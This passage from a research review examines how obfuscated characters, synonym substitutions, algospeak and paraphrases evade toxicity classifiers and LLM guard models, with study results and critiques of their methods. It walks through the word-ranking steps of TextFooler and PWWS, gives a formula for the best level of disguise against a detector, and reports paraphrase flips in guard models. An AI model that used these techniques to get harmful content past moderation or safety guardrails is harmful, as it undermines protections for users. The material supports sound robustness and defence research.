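Changing the decisive words hurt detection more than changing the background, as expected if models rely on those words. Adjusting for the share of characters changed hardly affected the difference. Changing both parts raised the false-negative rate by 12.5 points.

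Models lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the background changed, which is harder to explain because the insult and its target were exactly as in the original. Models may rely on the surrounding words to distinguish an attack from a quotation or a complaint. They may also treat strange characters as a sign of abuse. False positives rose by 4.8 points when only the background changed, almost as much as when only the decisive words did (5.1 points).

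Two annotators looked at 572 altered forms without any context and named the original character in 99.13% of their answers. The figure is high partly because the researchers had already excluded substitutions in which they could not recognise the original. Accuracy was 100% for foreign symbols and 99.08% for split characters, which implies that only about 30 of the 572 forms contained foreign symbols. In a side-by-side comparison, though, annotators preferred the version with foreign symbols in 148 of 200 cases and the split version in 20.

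### Decisions lost and gained

The counts below show how many decisions changed in each direction per 1,000 paired evaluations. They are calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for each label.

| | Right on altered text | Wrong on altered text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original text | 381 | 122 | 503 |
| Wrong on original text | 72 | 425 | 497 |
| Total | 453 | 547 | 1,000 |

Models were right about only 50.3% of the original texts, compared with about 65% on the balanced subset. Per 1,000 texts, they lost 122 of their 503 correct decisions (24.3%) and gained 72 new ones, a net loss of 5.0 percentage points. The gains were about 7 points, whereas the subset's accuracy would suggest 11.

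Few of these gains probably come from better understanding. Models did worst on texts whose correct label was "context-dependent", and altering those texts raised accuracy from 5.9% to 10.1%. But of the texts in this group that models had labelled correctly before alteration, they labelled only 26.7% correctly afterward. Some labels probably became correct by chance as the models' answers became more varied.

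Some of the 194 changed decisions, and therefore part of the 24.3% loss, might be due to variation between runs rather than the altered characters. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. That reduces the variation but may not remove it, and they report no comparison of repeated runs on unaltered text.

However, random variation does not explain the main contrast well. It should affect all three versions of a text about equally, but conditioned accuracy was 13 points lower when both parts were altered than when only the background was altered. The variation must also be small for at least one model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98.1% of its correct decisions on the balanced subset even when both parts had split characters.

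### Pictures and warnings

Other models did much worse than Gemini. The next table gives conditioned accuracy on the balanced subset with both parts altered. Each model received the altered texts once as characters and once as pictures.

| Model | Split characters, as text | Split characters, as picture | Foreign symbols, as text | Foreign symbols, as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
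| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 57.6% | 43.3% | 52.5% |

All four models handled foreign symbols better in pictures than in text. In text, a Japanese symbol has a different code from the Chinese component it resembles, but a picture shows only its shape. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how computers encode the characters rather than how they look.

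Three of the four models did worse on split characters when these were shown as pictures, so pictures are not a general remedy. Averaged over all models and all three kinds of alteration, conditioned accuracy for foreign symbols was 76.2% as text and 80.7% as pictures. For split characters it was 83.6% as text and 78.1% as pictures. The averages for pictures leave out the two DeepSeek models, which Wang and colleagues tested only on text. In a test of two Intern models, changing the font improved results for split characters and worsened them for foreign symbols.

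Warning the models that the text might be deliberately disguised raised average conditioned accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. The effect on individual models varied more. When both parts of a text contained foreign symbols, the warning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.7% to 76.8% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 62.8% to 58.1%. The two Intern models gained more than most. On fully altered texts with split characters, their average rose from 67.0% to 78.0%. A longer prompt that also included examples of altered characters raised it to only 72.4%.

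### Errors in reading, recovery and judgment

Wang and colleagues asked each model to copy out the visible text, write down the message it thought the author intended, and then choose a label. They sorted the answers by the first step that went wrong:

- In 24.8% of answers, the model misread the visible text.
- In 12.0%, it read the text correctly but did not recover the intended message.
- In 32.8%, it recovered the message but chose the wrong label.
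- In 30.4%, all three steps were right.

These shares depend on how closely the model's wording has to match the reference. Moving from looser to stricter matching raised the share of reading errors from 16.7% to 33.8% and lowered the share of errors of judgment from 38.9% to 26.5%.

These results don't establish that altered characters mainly damage judgment. The models also mislabelled about half of the unaltered texts, and the study has no matching breakdown of those errors. Some of the errors counted as errors of judgment were also errors of recovery. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeated the split characters when asked for the intended message. Its answer was similar enough to the original to pass as a recovery, so its wrong label counted as an error of judgment.

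Models chose the right label for 45.3% of the altered texts but got all three steps right for only 30.4%. About a third of the correct labels therefore came with a faulty reading or recovery.

### Korean

Korean has an alphabet, but it groups the letters into blocks of one syllable each. A writer can therefore change one letter inside a block and keep nearly the same sound. For Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, specialists in Korean studied disguised writing on sites such as Agoda and Google Maps and sorted the changes into five classes. The study gives rough English equivalents:

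- *Sound*: "krazy kat" for "crazy cat".
- *Shape*: "h@te sp33ch" for "hate speech".
- *Another script or language*: "see you mañana" for "see you tomorrow".
- *Order and spacing*: "fnuny sentnece" for "funny sentence".
- *Decoration*: symbols and emoji added around words that stay the same.

The researchers applied between two and four of these classes to each text. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual classifier, on ordinary Korean. Its F1 score was 95.06 on ordinary texts and 53.66 on disguised ones. Random guessing would score about 50, because half the texts were toxic.

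People restored the disguised texts more accurately than language models did. Three native speakers rewrote 500 of them in normal spelling and scored 82.1 out of 100 for overlap with the original characters. Qwen2.5, a language model the researchers had trained for the task, scored 36.3. GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 on the neutral texts after seeing five examples.

Lee and colleagues compared the five classes using HateBERT, a classifier they had trained on disguised texts. Its error rate was lowest for changes of sound (27%) and highest for changes of order and spacing (35%) and for decoration (36%). Every text combined several classes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one of them. Still, the ranking differs from results in Chinese, where sound-alikes were the hardest change for models. A Korean writer who imitates a sound can change one letter and keep most of the syllable, whereas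 a Chinese writer replaces the whole character with one that has an unrelated meaning.

### How much depends on the writing system

Detectors did better in the English studies than in the Chinese and Korean ones, but language may not be the reason, because the studies also differ in the changes they made and the models they tested. In *NoisyHate*, each English comment has one altered word, while the Chinese sentences in *ToxiCloakCN* have about 30% of their characters altered and the Korean texts combine several kinds of change. The Korean classifiers are also far smaller than the models that scored well on HateCheck. None of these studies tested the same models on comparable changes in several languages.

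Some of the gap probably exists before anyone disguises the text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that detection is uneven across scripts and dialects, and across languages with little training data. If a detector already classifies ordinary text in a language with low confidence, a spelling change can more easily cause it to miss harmful content.

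The writing system determines which disguises are possible. Chinese writers can split a character into meaningful components, which English letters don't have. They can also swap a character for one that sounds like it. The substitute is almost always a real character, so it looks wrong only in the context of the whole phrase, and a spelling corrector that looks for non-words would miss it. A misspelled English word is usually not another word, so such a corrector could catch it.

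A model's ability to detect disguised harmful text seems to depend largely on its training data. Substituting traditional Chinese characters barely affected detection, even though each one differed from the character it replaced. When Lee and colleagues trained XLM-R on disguised Korean texts, its score on such texts rose from 53.66 to 89.57, and its score on ordinary texts rose slightly, to 96.30. The Korean script itself was evidently not the obstacle, but the test texts were disguised by the same rules as the training texts, so a new kind of disguise could still reduce detection.

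## Word substitutions and coded language

Replacing whole words in a text may change its meaning. This is a constant problem for programs that search for replacement words. People who invent coded terms face it too, because a term obscure enough to escape a filter may also confuse some readers.

### How a program chooses the words

Suppose a classifier scores film reviews between 0 and 1 and calls anything above 0.5 positive. It gives "A funny and moving film with a great cast" a score of 0.94. To reverse that decision with few changes, a program first measures how much each word matters. It deletes the word, queries the classifier again and records the fall in the score:

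> *I*(*w*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the score of the whole review and *I*(*w*) is the importance of the word *w*. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| funny | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| moving | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| cast | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The program starts with "great" and tries near-synonyms. "Good" lowers the score to 0.90 and "big" lowers it to 0.66. Neither reverses the decision, so the program keeps "big" and moves on to "funny". With "big" in place, "amusing" lowers the score to 0.58 and "laughable" lowers it to 0.31. The program picks "laughable", and the classifier labels the review negative.

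The result is "A laughable and moving film with a big cast". Each new word is close to some sense of the old one, but the review now insults the film and no longer praises the actors. Many readers would also call it negative, so the classifier's label is hardly a mistake. With "amusing" instead of "laughable", the review would have stayed favourable and the classifier would still have labelled it correctly.

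A similarity constraint is meant to prevent this kind of drift. The program converts the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers and rejects any substitute that makes the lists too different. But most of the sentence stays the same, so a bad substitute can easily pass. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that such checks often fail to exclude words that change the meaning.

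### TextFooler and PWWS

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works much like the program in the example. It skips function words such as "the" and "when", takes up to 50 near neighbours of each important word, and keeps those that are the same part of speech and pass the sentence check. If several substitutes reverse the decision, it chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. It also refines the importance score by adding the rise in the other label's score when deleting a word reverses the decision by itself. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, this doubles the word's importance.

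On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words, and it queried the model 166 times per review. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from choosing which words to change.

PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", ranks words differently. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), who describe it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each word, PWWS first finds the synonym that lowers the score most. It then measures the word's saliency, which is the fall in the score when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The order of replacement depends on both:

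> *H*(*w*) = φ(*S*(*w*)) × Δ*P*(*w*)

*S*(*w*) is the saliency, Δ*P*(*w*) is the fall caused by the best synonym, and φ turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS therefore ranks the words after testing substitutes, whereas TextFooler ranks them before.

PWWS and TextFooler can change words in a different order even in the short review above. Suppose that marking a word as unknown has the same effect as deleting it, and that replacing only "funny" with "laughable" would lower the score by 0.39, while replacing only "great" with "big" would lower it by 0.28. The saliency is 0.24 for "great" and 0.13 for "funny", but the function φ uses exponentials, so their weights differ by only about 12%. The larger fall from "laughable" outweighs this difference, so PWWS changes "funny" first, whereas TextFooler starts with "great".

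PWWS reduced one older neural network's accuracy on long film reviews from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words. But the drift in meaning seen in the invented example also occurs in practice. In one sample from Ren and colleagues, PWWS changes "this movie was funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", and the classifier switches from positive to negative. PWWS may also replace a name with another of the same kind, such as one place with another, which changes what the sentence is about.

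Both programs are now of only historical interest as attacks because their original targets are long out of date, but they are still used for testing. TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, includes a version of PWWS, and *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) used both programs among 25 methods for altering toxic comments. Researchers can test a new detector on a fixed set of the resulting texts without running a new search. The share of these texts that got past four detectors ranged from 7% to 77%.

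### How often the substitutes change the meaning

Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, while 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a valid replacement but "urge" is not, although WordNet lists both as synonyms of "recommend". A program identified the senses and may have made errors, but the gap is too wide for errors alone to explain.

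People's ratings of how well a substitution preserves meaning depend on whether they judge whole sentences or individual words. Jin and colleagues showed raters whole sentences and got an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters judged individual word pairs, with or without context, and generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning. Both results can be true because one bad substitute in a 20-word sentence leaves the other 19 words unchanged.

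Synonym attacks succeed far less often under stricter limits on meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that 38% of the changes made by two synonym methods introduced grammatical errors. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgments and tightened the grammar checks, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, showing that much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from invalid examples.

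An altered text used to test abuse detection doesn't have to keep its exact meaning, as long as it is still abusive. People judged 88.5% of a sample of *TaeBench*'s raw texts to be toxic, a much higher share than Chiang and Lee's 20% would suggest. A substitute word can have the wrong sense and still be an insult. About one in nine of the sampled texts were no longer toxic, and a detector is right to let them through. *TaeBench* kept 264,672 of 936,742 texts after removing duplicates and those that failed automatic checks of grammar, naturalness and toxicity.

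### Word and character attacks on sentiment classifiers

Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, compared word and character changes in film reviews. The five models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet, which are small classifiers from 2018 and 2019 rather than the large language models named in the title. BERTAttack used a language model to propose replacement words, ChecklistAttack took them only from a list prepared in advance, and TypoAttack introduced typing errors. The table gives the range across the five models.

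| Method | Reviews misclassified | Words changed per review | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTAttack | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| TypoAttack | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| ChecklistAttack | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | 2.1–2.3 |

Free replacement of words did the most damage, but typing errors changed fewer words and were harder to notice. Some replacements were also poor, as when "ample opportunity for large-scale action and suspense" became "ample need for large-scale action and screenplay" in one review. Vitorino and colleagues do not state how many reviews they altered, but every misclassification rate is a multiple of ten, as it would be with a sample of ten reviews. A ten-point gap between two models could therefore come from a single review.

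These results may not carry over to abuse detection, even for the same models. A favourable review often praises several things, so it can lose one word of praise and stay favourable, whereas an abusive comment may depend on a single insult. In an example from *TaeBench*, a program got a comment past the classifier by changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks", which removed the abuse. Changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead", by contrast, left a real insult that the classifier missed.

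Unlike in film reviews, the target of a remark can also change the correct label. If a policy prohibits attacks on particular groups, replacing a group's name with "people" may turn hate speech into ordinary rudeness, even though the tone stays the same.

Mistakes may also be easier to cause in one direction than in the other. When the *TaeBench* researchers searched for versions of harmless texts that a detector would flag, the same 25 methods produced 102,667 examples, about a ninth as many as in the other direction. Jin and colleagues also found that making a classifier label a real news article as fake was much easier than the reverse. A single combined misclassification rate for positive and negative reviews hides such differences.

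### Euphemisms and codes that people invent

People used euphemisms long before automated moderation. PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?* gives "Grandma's no longer with us" as an everyday example. Changing words because of automated moderation is a newer practice called algospeak. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) defines it as deliberately shortening, misspelling or substituting specific words in social media posts. The best-known example is "unalive", for "kill" or "die".

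The people who coin these terms have to guess what will work, because they cannot see a detector's scores as TextFooler can. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, and most tried to anticipate how the platform's algorithm would process their videos while making sure their audience could still find them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the beliefs behind algospeak folk theories. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, suggests that users may avoid the plain word only because nobody is willing to test what happens if they use it. YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny having a list of banned words, according to Philenews' *Social Media*. The widespread use of a coded term is therefore poor evidence that it gets past a detector, or that the plain word would be caught.

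Many people who use coded language are not hiding anything harmful. Hindustan Times' *Seggs, grape, unalive* describes Tanaya Narendra, a sexual-health educator who writes "seggs" in her subtitles. Meta had flagged several of her medical videos as sexual content and stopped recommending her account to people who did not follow it. Others use coded language to spread hate. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) reports that far-right accounts on TikTok use it to evade moderation and to show who belongs to the group.

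Codes change once outsiders learn them. Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a new spelling, and that people then move to other codes, images or gestures. This is a problem for classifiers trained on known examples. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. They split the data so that posts found with the same search term never appeared in both the training and test sets. Two trained classifiers labeled only 68% of the posts correctly, while GPT-5.4, with four worked examples in its prompt, labeled 78.5% correctly.

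Even GPT-5.4 recognised coded posts less often when an ordinary word or sign had acquired a new meaning (56%) than when spellings were altered (80%). When the prompt described 11 ways of encoding a message, these figures rose to 71% and 94%. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which models explained dogwhistles (expressions with a hidden meaning for a particular group) better when the prompt defined the concept.

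### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

A code that hides a message from software can hide it from people too. Philenews describes a creator who began calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed his videos, and some of his audience no longer knew whom he meant. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. Let *d* be the amount of alteration. The share of readers who still understand the message is roughly

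> *U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 towards 0. At *d* = β the exponent is zero, so half the readers understand. The steepness of the fall depends on α. Readers who share more background knowledge have a higher β, so a close community can use heavier codes than a general audience.

If *D*(*d*) is the probability that a detector flags the message, the best amount of alteration for someone trying to evade it is the one that maximises

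> *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

As a hypothetical example, suppose 95% of readers understand a lightly disguised message and the detector flags it 90% of the time. Multiplying the share of readers who understand it by the 10% chance that it escapes detection gives 0.095. A medium disguise that 80% understand and the detector flags 40% of the time gives 0.48, and a heavy one that 20% understand and the detector flags 5% of the time gives 0.19. The medium disguise works best because the detector usually catches the light one and few readers understand the heavy one.

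To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the six words in each that most influenced its decision to label the statement misinformation. A researcher then altered these words by hand, starting with the most influential. The researcher applied seven kinds of change to each statement, each at five levels from about 10% to about 50% of the words, producing 700 texts.

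The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. In one experiment, each model decided whether a statement contained misinformation. In the other, it tried to restore the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. No people took part, so the second experiment is only a stand-in for testing human understanding.

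The table shows how many of the seven models got significantly worse as the alteration increased. It also gives the median estimate, across the seven models, of the level at which performance fell to half. "Unclear" means the curve fitted most models poorly.

| Kind of change | Detection got worse | Detection at half | Reconstruction got worse | Reconstruction at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | 5 of 7 | above level 5 | 1 of 7 | unclear |
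| Respelling as another word | 7 of 7 | 4.0 | 7 of 7 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 7 of 7 | 4.6 | 5 of 7 | unclear |
| Emoji | 6 of 7 | 3.8 | 4 of 7 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase of a word | 7 of 7 | 4.3 | 6 of 7 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 7 of 7 | 2.2 | 5 of 7 | 0.8 |
| Spelling by sound | 6 of 7 | above level 5 | 6 of 7 | unclear |

"7 of 7" for code words means that all seven models detected less as the number of code words rose, not that all seven detected the misinformation. Fillies and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they take the 6 of 7 for emoji as a sign of reliable detection. They also take the 1 of 7 for misspellings as a sign that models could not restore the words, but GPT-4o mini restored most of the misspelled words at every level, and its performance did not decline.

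The reported figures also contain smaller discrepancies. The individual results add up to 45 significant declines in detection out of 49 and 34 in reconstruction, but the text gives 42 and 33. The half-way level for GPT-4o mini's detection of code words is 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another. None of this changes the main pattern, in which code words harmed detection the most and misspellings and phonetic spellings harmed it the least. This fits the finding that recent models cope well with disguised English spelling.

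### Flagging a message without decoding it

With code words, emoji and paraphrases, all seven models' reconstruction rates fell to half at a lower level of perturbation than their detection rates did, so the models often flagged statements whose original words they could not restore. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a model that answered "death" where the original had "die" would probably have failed the 95% test despite understanding the statement. Even so, GPT-4o mini restored only 40% of the statements after one code-word substitution and missed half of them only after about three.

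One explanation is that the unaltered words reveal the topic. If someone replaces "mask" in a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen, the words "brain" and "oxygen" remain, and the myth is well known. Another is that the disguised sentence is also false when read literally, so a model can call "If you wear a teapot, your brain gets no oxygen" misinformation without suspecting a code. A model may also react to how strange the text is. Fillies and colleagues did not disguise any true statements in the same way, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how often the models would raise false alarms.

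*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) provides better evidence that models can recognise a code without understanding it. The study examined Chinese restaurant and shop reviews on Google Maps, where some customers use coded wording to hide complaints from the business. One of its seven categories, "cipher", contains reviews that make no sense and that the researchers could not decode. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified this category best, probably because gibberish is easier to notice than a sensible phrase with a second meaning. When it labelled a review as cipher, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 48% for sound-alikes that form a real phrase.

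This kind of flag shows only that a text is unusual. The most common coded spelling in the reviews was a character that made the writer sound cute, and most of the other coded spellings concerned food and service. A moderation system that treated coded spellings as a sign of harm would flag all of them.

Because coded language is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews, 19 (0.35%) contained coded language. Their full dataset has a higher share, 900 out of 7,744, because they searched for more examples. On the detection task, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. If those figures apply to the full dataset, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At these rates, it would flag about 15 of the 19 coded restaurant reviews and 167 uncoded ones, so about eleven out of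 twelve flags would be wrong. The real share of wrong flags could be lower, since some uncoded reviews were included in the dataset because they resembled coded ones.

Better prompts do not remove the problem. When Firoozfar and colleagues described the 11 kinds of encoding to GPT-5.4, it found 62% of the coded expressions instead of 48%, but the share of its finds that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. They warn against using such results for automatic enforcement, because vulnerable people protect themselves with the same codes that others use to spread abuse. In Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun says that TikTok's moderation already affects marginalised users most. Automatic enforcement could reduce the audience of someone like Narendra, who adopted a code because a filter misjudged her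 plain words.

Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using one system to identify how a message is disguised and a separate model or human reviewer to judge whether it is harmful. They have not yet tested this arrangement.

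## Paraphrase and changes of tone

A paraphrase can replace every word of a sentence and still make the same claim, whereas a code word leaves most of the sentence unchanged. A detector that has learned to associate certain words with abuse may therefore find none of them in a paraphrase. The table shows an insult and three ways to rewrite it.

| Kind of rewriting | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Chess players are stupid people. |
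| Neutral paraphrase | Those who play chess lack intelligence. |
| Change of tone | Alas, good reader, the chess player was ever a stranger to thought. |
| Implicit restatement | Demanding jobs go to clever people. No chess player in this town has ever held a demanding job. |

A neutral paraphrase rewords a claim without changing its tone, while a change of tone keeps only the claim. An implicit restatement omits the claim but gives reasons from which a reader will probably infer it.

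*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, found that the services relied too heavily on the names of identity groups. They often flagged harmless texts containing those names and had trouble detecting hate that was implicit or that described the group in other words. When they missed implicit hate, words such as "strong" and "brave" had often made them more likely to classify the text as harmless.

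### Paraphrased answers from a chatbot

Guard models are also vulnerable to rewording. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) report in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* that simple changes to the input, such as typing errors and veiled expressions, could get past most of the 15 guard models they tested.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied the chatbot's answers rather than the user's messages. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to them. The same model then paraphrased each answer, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. Finally, it compared each paraphrase with the original, with instructions to be strict and watch for negations, and only paraphrases it judged to have the same meaning stayed in the set. These perturbations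 were fixed, unlike the paraphrases in HateBench.

The study tested a larger and a smaller version of each of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each gives an answer a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the label changes at 0.5. An original answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated the share of flipped answers separately for original answers scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 or more) or in between.

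| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

Confidently safe answers almost never flipped, while between a third and three quarters of the confidently unsafe ones did. The unsafe groups were probably small, since 35.7% and 53.1% would correspond to 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. The rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because an answer counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes it.

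Pinneri and Louizos also used paraphrases that people had written and checked, with 19 alternative ways to refuse a request and 16 to agree with the user. A refusal is safe whatever the question was, so its wording should hardly affect the score. On average it didn't, and Llama Guard 8B's mean scores for the refusals ranged from 0.959 to 0.999. But for at least one question, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 0.96 lower than the standard refusal, moving from almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe. A refusal that mentioned "harmful discussions" never differed from the standard refusal by more than 0.03. One refusal in pirate language ("Ahoy, matey!") varied less than the plain apology, so odd wording was not the main problem.

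Agreement is harder to assess, because whether "That's a great point" is safe depends on the point. Pinneri and Louizos therefore counted only the questions for which the guard model had rated the original agreement safe. Mean scores for the other wordings ranged from 0.917 to 0.982, and the largest differences on a single question ranged from 0.36 to 0.93. The lowest mean was for "Absolutely—your reasoning is sound, and I stand by it", which may partly deserve its lower score because it endorses the point more firmly than some of the others. The smaller guard models varied more than the larger ones, especially on agreement.

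### Training a guard model to give consistent scores

To reduce these differences, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. This needs no human labels, because the target comes from the model's own scores:

1. The guard model scores every paraphrase, and a program selects sets for training, partly by how much their scores vary.
2. The program converts each score *p* into log-odds, *z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1.
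3. It checks whether the values have a longer tail on one side. If *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, the measure is (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).
4. It chooses the target. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is low in the range, for example at the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, it is high, for example at the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th.
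5. Training adjusts a small number of added parameters to bring every score closer to the target *p̂*, by reducing the average distance:

> *L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|

Suppose five paraphrases of a hostile remark receive safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The measure of skew is about 0.7, which indicates a tail of high scores, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.15. Training then mainly lowers the scores of the two paraphrases that the model labelled safe. Using the mean, 0.39, as the target would instead raise the three scores that were already correct. In the experiments, the mean often gave the fewest flips, but largely by pushing scores towards safe, and accuracy fell.

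The rule is less cautious in the opposite case, when four paraphrases score high and one scores low, because training then raises the low score. That helps if the low score was a mistake, but does harm if that paraphrase was more hostile than the rest.

The next table gives average flip rates for the six guard models. The last two rows split the answers only at 0.5, where the label changes.

| Original score | Before training | After training |
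|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 52.1% | 7.8% |
| In between | 55.6% | 36.3% |
| Confidently safe | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average of these three rates | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Unsafe (below 0.5) | 68.1% | 44.7% |
| Safe (0.5 or above) | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Pinneri and Louizos report the fall from 36.1% to 14.9% as their main result. Average accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels, rose from 66.3% to 67.9%, and only the smaller Granite Guardian became slightly less accurate. The reported improvement of about 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy.

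In the last two rows, flips among unsafe answers fell by only about a third, and flips among safe answers rose in five of the six models. The three-group average exaggerates the improvement because training also moves answers from one confidence group to another. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the log-odds by a constant. This changes no decisions because it cannot move a score across 0.5, but it cut the three-group average for the smaller ShieldGemma from 35.0% to 1.0%.

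### When a language model certifies equal meaning

A flip is an error only if the paraphrase means the same as the original, and here the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgment on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They state that over 90% of the pairs it accepted were highly similar, but in their detailed results that figure holds only with a looser standard of similarity or for the model's most confident answers. Their chosen standard was a rating of at least 4. The model accepted about 301 pairs at that standard, and 108 of them (36%) were rated below 4.

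Its error rate on real paraphrases was probably lower, since most attempted paraphrases succeed and many of the test pairs were unrelated. It accepted 57% of the equivalent test pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the raw paraphrases were good, about 4% of those it approved would be bad. But a single bad paraphrase can produce a flip, and at that rate more than a third of sets of ten approved paraphrases would contain at least one bad one.

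Some of the published examples change the meaning. Llama Guard 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The original excludes everyone, while the new version excludes only people without permission and sounds like routine security advice. In another pair, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50, and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. This rewording turns a dry legal statement into a familiar taunt, and a human moderator might well treat the two differently.

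Language models used to judge whether a text is harmful have the same difficulty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared these judges' labels with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance in tests with adversarial attacks. Some attacks seemed more successful than they were because the judges mislabeled harmless outputs as harmful.

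### Stories, pirates and apologies

Changes of tone affected guard models more than neutral paraphrases did, at least for safe answers. Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate. On average, 18% of confidently safe answers flipped, compared with 0.5% for neutral paraphrases. Training on neutral paraphrases reduced flips among confidently unsafe answers in all six models, but flips among confidently safe ones increased in three.

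*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of tone because people relabelled the rewritten texts. A language model rewrote 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Annotators then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases for each style.

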